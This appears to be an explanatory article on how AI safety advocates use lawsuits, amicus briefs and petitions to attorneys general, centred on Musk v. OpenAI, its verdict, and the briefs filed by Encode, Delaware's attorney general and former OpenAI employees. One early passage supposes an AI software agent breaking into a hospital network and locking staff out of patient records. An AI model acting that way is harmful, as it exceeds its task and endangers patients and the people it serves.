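# Strategic litigation and amicus briefs by AI safety advocates

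## What are strategic litigation and amicus briefs, and how can a court affect an AI developer?

Strategic litigation, or impact litigation, is the practice of bringing or joining a lawsuit to change law, policy or an industry's conduct, beyond the result for the parties. An amicus brief (from the Latin *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court") is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Civil rights, environmental and consumer groups in the United States have used both for decades. More recently, people who worry that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale have filed briefs in other people's lawsuits, including Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and have pressed state officials to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. Since November 2026 they have also had their own suit, in which they ask a court to halt the development of more capable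 models.

AI groups use the term "strategic litigation" for quite different kinds of cases. *Policy in Action*, from the US advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, applies it to suits the group helped launch against OpenAI, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over psychological and social harm. The group hopes these suits will set precedents on product liability, AI product design and free speech. *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for a talk by the head of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), presents the same tool as a means to AI safety. The notice describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. Under ordinary civil procedure, a group that fears a future disaster may be unable to get its case heard, whereas a user whom a chatbot has already hurt has an injury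 to bring to court.

### A civil suit from complaint to appeal

Suppose an AI company's software agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a small hospital's network and locks staff out of patient records for two days. The hospital sues the company. Its complaint, the document that opens the case, sets out the facts, the legal claims and the remedies the hospital wants, which are damages and an order that the company stop running such agents unsupervised. The hospital can sue in a federal trial court because its claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which lets victims of a break-in sue.

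The hospital first needs standing, the requirement that a plaintiff be the right person to sue. In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a ruling could remedy. The hospital easily meets this test, but a safety group that only read about the break-in does not. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that a group cannot create an injury by spending money on a campaign. The group can sue for its members if one of them was hurt. Otherwise it has to find an injured plaintiff and supply the lawyers, which is how much strategic litigation starts. State courts apply their own tests, and some are looser.

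The hospital must also sue within the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. Under the anti-hacking statute, it has two years from the break-in or from the day it discovered the damage. A plaintiff who waits too long can lose a strong case without any ruling on whether the defendant did wrong.

The company will probably respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. It would have a decent argument, since the statute covers intentional access and nobody at the company meant the agent to enter the hospital's network. The judge decides the motion on written argument. This is the earliest point at which an outsider's brief is likely to matter, because the question is purely legal and the answer will affect people who have no part in the case.

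Lawsuits take years, so the hospital may also ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops or requires conduct while the case is being decided. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the hospital must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an order would serve the public interest. Outsiders can brief the judge, especially on the public interest. The federal rules also provide for the plaintiff to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Judges often set the bond low for public-interest plaintiffs, but they don't have to, and pausing a large AI company's product could cause losses too large for a charity to cover. Either side can appeal the ruling immediately.

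*Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about government policy, weakened trial judges' power to issue injunctions that extend beyond the parties, according to *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At Judiciary Panel*, a report by the legal news service Law360 on an October 2026 meeting of judicial advisers. The decision probably matters less for a suit against a company, because the Court accepted that an order which gives the plaintiff full relief may help others too. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music. If a judge makes him turn it down for the plaintiff, the rest of the street benefits as well.

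If the case survives dismissal, it enters discovery, when the parties can compel documents and testimony. The hospital's lawyers could demand the agent's activity logs and the company's internal safety reviews, and question engineers under oath. The parties can also subpoena people outside the case. An amicus has none of these powers. Judges commonly issue protective orders to keep trade secrets confidential, though a newspaper or an advocacy group may ask the judge to unseal court filings.

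After discovery, the judge can rule without a trial if the parties do not dispute any fact that matters to the outcome. Around one in a hundred federal civil cases goes to trial. At trial, a jury usually decides claims for damages, while the judge decides whether to issue a permanent injunction. Outsiders have almost no part in the trial unless someone calls them as witnesses. Their briefs become useful again afterwards, when the judge considers remedies.

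The loser generally has 30 days to appeal. Appeal judges hear no witnesses and mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, but they decide legal questions for themselves, and their published decisions bind the trial courts below them. Amicus briefs are most common at this stage.

An outsider who wants to do more than file a brief can ask to intervene, which means joining the case as a party. No general rule yet governs intervention in appeals. A working draft in Eid (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, calls intervention "disfavored" and names the amicus brief as the preferred way for a nonparty to be heard. Under the draft, a would-be intervenor needs its own legal interest in the appeal, beyond concern about the precedent. Most strategic litigants have only that concern, so the draft would limit them to amicus briefs.

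### How an amicus brief reaches the judge

No general rule governs amicus briefs in federal trial courts. Someone who wants to submit one files a motion asking for permission, usually with the brief attached, and the judge has wide discretion to accept or refuse it. Some districts have local rules. The one in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., for example, uses the same disclosure requirements as the rule for appeals.

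Judges differ on how readily to accept amicus briefs. Richard Posner, on the appeals court in Chicago, refused one in 1997, complaining that most merely repeat an ally's arguments. He would accept a brief only if a party lacked competent lawyers, the decision might directly affect the amicus in another case, or the amicus had information or a perspective that the parties' lawyers could not offer. Samuel Alito, then on the appeals court in Philadelphia, argued in 2002 that courts should normally grant leave to file, because judges can easily disregard a useless brief. Trial judges may follow either approach.

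Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs amicus briefs in the federal courts of appeals. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* (2026), a copy of the rule dated 23 March 2026, the federal government and the states may file as of right. Everyone else needs the consent of all parties or leave of the court. A motion for leave must include the proposed brief and explain the movant's interest and why the brief would be relevant and desirable. The brief may be up to half the length of a party's main brief, or 6,500 words under the usual limit, and is due seven days after the main brief of the side it supports. The amicus needs permission to file a reply or speak at the hearing, and the court may strike a brief that would force a judge off the case. The Supreme Court has its own rule, which since 2023 has required neither consent nor leave.

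Rule 29 also makes a private amicus disclose some facts about who stands behind the brief:

- whether a party's lawyer wrote any part of it;
- whether a party or its lawyer contributed money intended to fund preparing or submitting it;
- whether anyone else did, other than the amicus, its members or its lawyers, and if so, who.

These duties cover only money meant for the brief. The statement does not have to name a foundation that gave a safety group a general grant, even if the group spent some of the grant on the brief. It also does not have to name a member of the group who paid for the brief outright. In a trial court, whether these duties apply depends on a local rule or the judge.

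A stricter version of Rule 29 was in development for years but has not become law. The judges and lawyers who draft the appellate rules sent it to the Supreme Court in October 2025. It would have required an organisation to name any member of less than a year's standing who gave more than $100 towards a brief. Dever and Eid (2026), the judges who chaired the committees responsible, withdrew it on 10 March 2026 in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*. They explained that senior colleagues feared public disclosure might deter people from contributing to their own organisation's briefs. The appellate amendments that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress on 8 April therefore change only a form for people who cannot afford court fees, with effect from 1 December 2026. The older text of Rule 29 remains in force in December 2026.

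The drafting committee then voted 5–1, with one abstention, to drop the clause on new members, as Eid records. The revised draft would count pledges as well as payments, set a $100 threshold, and require an amicus to disclose whether a party holds majority ownership or control of it. The next committee up approved this version unanimously on 3 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). The U.S. Courts' tracking page, *DRI Center for Law and Public Policy (23-AP-A)*, lists the next step as submission to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. The Supreme Court would then have to adopt the rule. New rules go to Congress by 1 May and take effect on 1 December, so this one could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

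The proposal's standard for unhelpful briefs may matter more to safety groups than its funding clauses. As worded in the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a brief that adds nothing relevant to what the parties have said "burdens the court, and its filing is disfavored." Under that standard, a group would do better by offering technical knowledge that neither side has provided than by only registering its support for a side. The 2026 changes were aimed at other issues.

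Parties to a lawsuit face less scrutiny than amici over who funds them. No nationwide federal rule requires a plaintiff to name a lawsuit's backers. In October 2026, Law360 reported that judicial advisers were still debating such a rule for third-party litigation finance, in which investors fund a suit for a share of the proceeds. *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule* (Boysen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and other large companies asked the judiciary in September to tighten disclosure of such funding. A charitable grant to a public-interest law group differs from litigation finance because the donor takes no share of any award.

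### Petitioning an attorney general

Someone who has no standing to sue and no case to file a brief in can still petition a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who also supervises charities. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring did this because a nonprofit controlled the company. A petition can be a letter, a formal complaint or a list of signatures, and the petitioner doesn't have to show any injury. The attorney general can investigate, demand documents, negotiate or sue on the public's behalf.

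Advocates have less control as amici or petitioners than as parties to a lawsuit. A party chooses its claims, gathers evidence, and decides whether to settle or appeal, but it also bears the cost and the risk of losing. An amicus gets one chance to persuade a judge about a dispute that the parties have framed and can settle without consulting it. A petitioner has no right to a reply and can do little except publicize the inaction if the attorney general does nothing.

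### How a case can change a company's conduct

A court can affect an AI developer most directly by ordering it to do something or to stop. Record companies sued Napster, a music-sharing service, in 1999 and won a preliminary injunction that required it to block copyrighted songs. Napster took the service offline in July 2001, before any trial. A company that defies an order risks contempt of court, with fines that can grow each day. But an injunction binds only the defendant and those who act with it, so the order against Napster did not stop its users from moving to rival services.

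Damages work less directly, by making a decision expensive after the fact. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager severely burned when a Pinto's fuel tank ruptured in a crash. The judge cut that to $3.5 million. The original award was large enough to give a company of Ford's size a reason to redesign its cars, but the reduced one was arguably an ordinary business expense.

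Sometimes the documents a lawsuit uncovers matter more than its verdict. Around 2000 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont. Through discovery, his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 100,000 pages on a chemical called PFOA, including the company's own research on its toxicity. He passed the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's charge that it had withheld what it knew.

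A precedent can affect companies outside the case. In 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to the driver of a car with a defective wheel, even though he had bought it from a dealer. Courts in other states followed over the next decades, making manufacturers generally answerable to the people who used their products. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a litigant who wants a precedent usually needs a ruling from an appeals court.

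A settlement gives that up in exchange for certainty, and it can contain terms that a judge might not have ordered. In 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, under an Illinois privacy statute. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its database of faces, though no court had ruled that residents of other states were entitled to that protection.

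Lawsuits also put pressure on regulators, as in the DuPont case, and on investors. In August 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup. Shares in Bayer, which had just bought the manufacturer, fell by about a tenth on the next trading day. Higher courts later cut the award to around $20 million, but thousands of similar claims followed. In 2021 Bayer announced that it would remove the disputed ingredient, glyphosate, from its US lawn and garden products. It maintained that glyphosate was safe and said the risk of further litigation was its only reason.

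## What was Musk v. OpenAI about, and how was it decided?

*Musk v. OpenAI*, formally *Musk v. Altman*, is a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk lost three weeks later because he had sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

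### From a nonprofit to a lawsuit

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, set out the early history in her ruling of 15 January 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". OpenAI's incorporation papers committed it to technology that would benefit the public, and to seeking to open-source that technology "when applicable". They also ruled out organising it for anyone's private gain.

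Musk and Altman were co-chairs. Musk gave about $38 million, made up of quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. An earlier ruling put the total above $44 million. By 2017 the founders believed they would need far more money than donors could supply. The other three leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. That September he wrote that he would stop paying unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent.

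In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. The subsidiary capped investors' returns and promised the rest to the nonprofit, but an OpenAI representative later testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all the nonprofit's intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and $2 billion more in 2021, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion. Altman had emailed Musk a draft of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither email, and OpenAI later used both in its defence.

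Musk started a rival company, xAI, in March 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, mainly for breach of contract, but he withdrew that suit in June. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024 and expanded it in November to 26 claims, ranging from antitrust violations to fraud. xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, joined him as plaintiffs, and Microsoft became a defendant. The plaintiffs then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company before trial.

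### When a donation creates a charitable trust

Of Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust bore most directly on OpenAI's mission. If his donations created such a trust, OpenAI had a legal duty to use them for the purpose he attached to them.

Under California law, a charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose, and a giver who showed an intention to create it. The first two were fairly easy to establish here. The dispute was about what Musk had intended, because he had signed no gift agreement and had to rely on emails and conversations. Under the Restatement of Trusts, an American Law Institute summary of the law that courts often follow, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes.

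OpenAI contended that Musk had made an ordinary gift to support its general work. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026 that a donor can create a trust even if his conditions match what the charity already does, just as a donor can give to a research hospital on the condition that it use the money for medical research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had set his two conditions.

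The next issue was who could sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust, but it wanted to protect charities from harassing suits by the general public. It was less clear whether the donor, whom lawyers call the settlor, could sue. The second edition of the Restatement, from 1959, expressly excluded settlors, but the third, whose relevant part appeared in 2012, expressly includes them.

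In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. It maintained that California courts had never adopted the third edition's expansion of donors' rights. It also pointed out that Musk had given the money indirectly, first through YC.org, a charity that initially received donations on OpenAI's behalf, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and can only advise the fund on where to send it. In 2022 a federal appeals court had refused to let a donor sue over his fund's fees.

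Gonzalez Rogers rejected these arguments. She relied on a 2005 case in which a California appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship the donor had endowed. She noted that state courts had since looked to the third Restatement for guidance. In her view, the decision on fund fees did not apply because Musk was suing the charity that received the money and had exercised his right to advise the funds to send it there. OpenAI also argued that, as a Delaware corporation, it fell outside the California statute on who may sue. She answered that its assets, headquarters and main activities were in California.

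Her reasoning could help other large donors, but people who worry about OpenAI's conduct and never gave to it would still need another special interest or an attorney general willing to act.

### Why the judge refused an injunction in 2025

At a hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer said that Musk and Altman had been close and trusted each other. According to Fortune (2025), she said it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake". Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reported that she was also sceptical of how broad his requests were, but said that "something is going to trial in this case".

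The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 4 March, denied all four of the plaintiffs' requests. For the first, the plaintiffs had offered little beyond news articles to show that OpenAI had demanded that its investors not fund its competitors, as they alleged. The second, about people with roles at both Microsoft and OpenAI, failed because the two people concerned had already left OpenAI's board. Musk and Zilis lacked standing on the fourth, about self-dealing, because they no longer had any position at OpenAI.

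The third request was to stop the conversion. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chance of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up", and an injunction required more than an even chance. She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of conditions on the donations. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

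She then said that if Musk did prove a trust, preventing its breach would be in the public interest. The balance of hardship "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had made commitments not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money, meaning donations that had earned a tax deduction, to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause irreparable harm.

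Some of OpenAI's critics took these passages to mean that Musk had lost only because his standing was uncertain, so an attorney general bringing the same claim would probably win. The order does not seem to support that reading, because Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing in a footnote, at least for the purposes of the motion, and the toss-up was over whether a trust existed at all. An attorney general might have had an easier case, because he could have used OpenAI's own incorporation papers as well as Musk's emails, but that case was not before her. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, was more cautious in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). He thought the judge had concluded that there "might well be a charitable trust" but wanted more evidence before taking the extreme step of granting an injunction.

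Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, had filed an amicus brief on the injunction, as had Delaware's attorney general, and a group of former OpenAI employees later submitted one. Gonzalez Rogers offered a fast trial on the trust claim in autumn 2025, since she didn't expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial began in April 2026. OpenAI had completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it. Musk was therefore asking the court to undo a finished transaction, which is much harder for a judge to grant than a delay.

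### The trial and the verdict

Shortly before the trial, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense), and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, with none for himself.

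The judge had to decide these claims because they fell under equity, a body of law concerned with fairness that does not normally call for a jury. Federal judges may still seat an advisory jury, whose verdict they can adopt or reject. Gonzalez Rogers seated one and said beforehand that she would very likely follow its verdict.

OpenAI's main defence was the statute of limitations. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, starting when he discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to discover it. Counting back from the federal complaint, the trust claim was too late if that period began before 5 August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if it began before 5 August 2022. Even if the earlier state suit had paused the limitations period, it would probably not have saved the trust claim, because it would have moved the cut-off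 by only about five months.

Musk testified that he had not understood what was happening until late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment. According to the local news site SFist, he told jurors that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from the theft itself. His lawyers had argued before trial that OpenAI changed gradually and disclosed little about the size of the profit cap or how much the nonprofit had given up. OpenAI answered that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had both been public since 2019. Musk also testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and the record included a September 2020 public comment in which he called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

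In January Gonzalez Rogers had considered this evidence mixed enough to need a trial. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors took less than two hours to decide, beginning deliberations at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May and reaching a verdict by 10:23. The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, was an hour into his testimony when the clerk interrupted, according to Schrager, a reporter for the legal newspaper the Daily Journal.

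All nine jurors found that both claims against OpenAI were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. She adopted the finding in a written order on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis.

This kind of deadline makes it harder to challenge a gradual change in an organisation. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that profits were capped. By the time the loss was much easier to show, a court could find that the donor had known enough to sue years earlier.

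### What the verdict left undecided

Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found the claims late, so they did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. They also did not consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped, or OpenAI's argument that Musk should be denied a remedy for his own misconduct in trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

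Gonzalez Rogers twice answered the question of donors' standing in Musk's favour, but no appeals court has reviewed her answer. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* lists the question as unanswered.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quoted Musk as saying the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". In his view, Altman and Brockman had clearly stolen a charity, and the only question was when. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, treated the result as a judgment on the substance of the suit, saying it confirmed that Musk had made a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

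Both men claimed more than the jury had found. The verdict was more than a technicality because it rested on a factual finding. The jurors had to reject Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing, which was central to his story of a betrayed donor. But the verdict doesn't support his charge of theft, which the jurors never considered, or establish his motive, since a plaintiff can sue too late for good or bad reasons.

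### What the case made public

The most damaging document for OpenAI was a set of Brockman's private notes from 2017. That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and days later that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Gonzalez Rogers held that jurors could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. But the notes are also one person's thoughts during a tense negotiation, and OpenAI did not create a for-profit arm until more than a year later.

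Other documents came from Microsoft. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in 2018 that he could not imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". In 2022, when OpenAI was planning a restructuring, one of the aims it shared with Microsoft was to remove the nonprofit from formal control in order to "mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the tax-law term for a charity serving private interests. Critics of the restructuring saw this as evidence that OpenAI had considered ending the nonprofit's control more than two years before Musk's federal suit.

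Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, testified at the trial that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. The Next Web reports that five witnesses described Altman as dishonest and that he admitted under cross-examination to having "told the occasional lie". According to Musk's lawyers and the trial evidence, Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that had made deals with OpenAI, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion.

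The trial produced much less on safety. Each side accused the other of not caring enough about it, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence or arguing the point at length. Some jurors submitted questions about AI safety, and she would not let the lawyers answer them. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". She also remarked on the irony that Musk, who warned of the risks of OpenAI's for-profit structure, was building a for-profit company in the same field. Her restrictions followed from the claims he had brought, since whether OpenAI had broken the terms of a donation did not depend on how dangerous its models were.

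The governance disclosures are probably the part of the case most useful to safety advocates. Most of them came out through discovery, which Musk could use because he was a party. But they did not change the outcome, and they came too late to affect the attorneys general's reviews, which had finished the previous October.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk's lawyers said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal. They had to wait because federal courts normally allow an appeal only when the whole case is over, and the antitrust claims were still pending. On 19 May they asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which federal rules allow if there is no good reason for delay. The analysis on Mondaq, which cites court filings up to 10 August 2026, reported that she had not yet entered that judgment and that Musk had not filed a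 notice of appeal.

An appeal would be hard to win, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested this after the verdict. Musk might have a better chance arguing that she applied the wrong legal test for when the limitations period began, which is a question of law. Even if he won, the likely result would be another trial, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

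The remaining claims are about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors and making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. They also accuse OpenAI of false advertising. On 10 June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI has counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interfering with its business prospects. He and xAI denied the counterclaims in their answer of 10 August.

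On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor to mediate the entire dispute, including claims without a final judgment. If mediation fails, he is to help her manage the antitrust part of the case. A settlement could end the charitable trust claim before any appeals court considers it, leaving her rulings on donors' standing as those of a single trial judge.

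## What did the amicus briefs in Musk v. OpenAI argue, and did the judge use them?

Encode and Delaware's attorney general asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers in December 2024 for permission to file amicus briefs on OpenAI's restructuring, while Musk's request for a preliminary injunction was pending. She let both file, but her ruling denying the injunction cites neither brief. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file in April 2025, after that ruling, and she turned them down.

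### Encode on the public interest

Encode asked to file an amicus brief on 27 December 2024, a day after OpenAI published its plan to hand control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only Musk's request to stop the conversion, not his antitrust claims. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, signed it for the law firm Raines Feldman Littrell. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Law360 lists a separate Microsoft opposition to Encode among the court papers. Encode's lawyers pointed out that the judge had allowed outsiders to file in another case in 2020.

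Encode addressed only one of the requirements for an injunction, the public interest. It noted that Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. But Encode told the judge that she did not have to accept that AI posed an extinction risk, because the public already faced problems from AI such as disinformation and algorithmic bias.

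Most of the brief compared the legal duties of a charity's directors with those of a PBC's directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. Encode argued that OpenAI's directors therefore had to put safe and beneficial AI ahead of investors. A PBC's directors only have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and under the Delaware statute they owe no duty to the people the company is meant to benefit. Those people cannot sue, because Delaware gives that right to shareholders, who generally need at least 2% of the stock.

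Encode gave two examples of safeguards that would disappear. OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Encode asked how a company that owed its investors a return could legally do that for a rival. The other example came from an October 2022 text message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI had published the message two weeks before the brief, in a post meant to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit.

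Encode also argued that the nonprofit should not sell its control at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and Altman had said that AGI would be built exactly once. If that was right, Encode reasoned, no payment could make up for losing control over it.

Encode relied on OpenAI's own statements, so the judge did not have to decide how dangerous AI was. Its argument was weaker where it treated safety as a binding legal duty. Much of the support for that duty came from OpenAI's website and charter, while the purpose clause that Gonzalez Rogers later quoted from OpenAI's incorporation papers mentions public benefit and open source but not safety. The nonprofit also had less control in practice than on paper, since the board removed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

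Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, publicly supported the brief but did not sign it. Encode (2024) published his statement in a press release, along with one from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Hinton said letting OpenAI abandon its safety promises when they became inconvenient would send a bad message to other AI developers. Russell said the nonprofit board would be giving up its power to stop OpenAI from endangering humanity, which was the board's reason for existing.

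### What Delaware's attorney general told the court

Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, asked to file an amicus brief on 30 December 2024, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, describes her as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

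Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings took no position on the injunction. She told the judge that she was already reviewing the restructuring and had reached no conclusion. She was examining, among other things, whether the deal would impair OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether its directors were meeting their duties. If necessary, she would also apply Delaware's "entire fairness" test, under which insiders with an interest in a deal generally have to prove that both the price and the process were fair. She said she could ask OpenAI to change the terms or seek an injunction herself. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her brief at length.

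The essay suggests that Jennings may have been hinting at who should decide. Musk's lawyers seem to have read the brief similarly, and the judge let them respond. They argued that Delaware could not protect Musk or xAI and had no power over Microsoft. According to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025), they welcomed the investigation but said the state had already failed as a regulator.

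In January 2025 the Department of Justice also filed a statement of interest, addressing only the antitrust claims, on behalf of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission. The government can use such a statement to give its view in a case it has not joined. Piedmont Exedra reported that the filing endorsed no outcome, but that its reading of the antitrust laws seemed to match Musk's. Gonzalez Rogers denied both antitrust requests and did not mention the statement in her order.

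### The former employees' account

On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked permission to file a brief on behalf of the twelve former employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that most had held jobs related to AI safety or policy. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Richard Ngo. They had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, so unlike Encode they could describe from experience what the company had told its staff.

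The former employees said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control of the company to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep the company to its mission, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. They also cited Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he said that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would keep shares in the public benefit corporation but no longer control it.

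Like Encode, the former employees thought OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to help a safer rival. They added that shareholders would instead have an incentive to make the company "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

The filing included a three-page declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Markov described how departing staff had to agree never to criticise OpenAI in order to keep equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. He also called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. The signed documents are good evidence against Altman's denial, but much weaker evidence for Markov's inference that OpenAI never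 meant to honour its charter.

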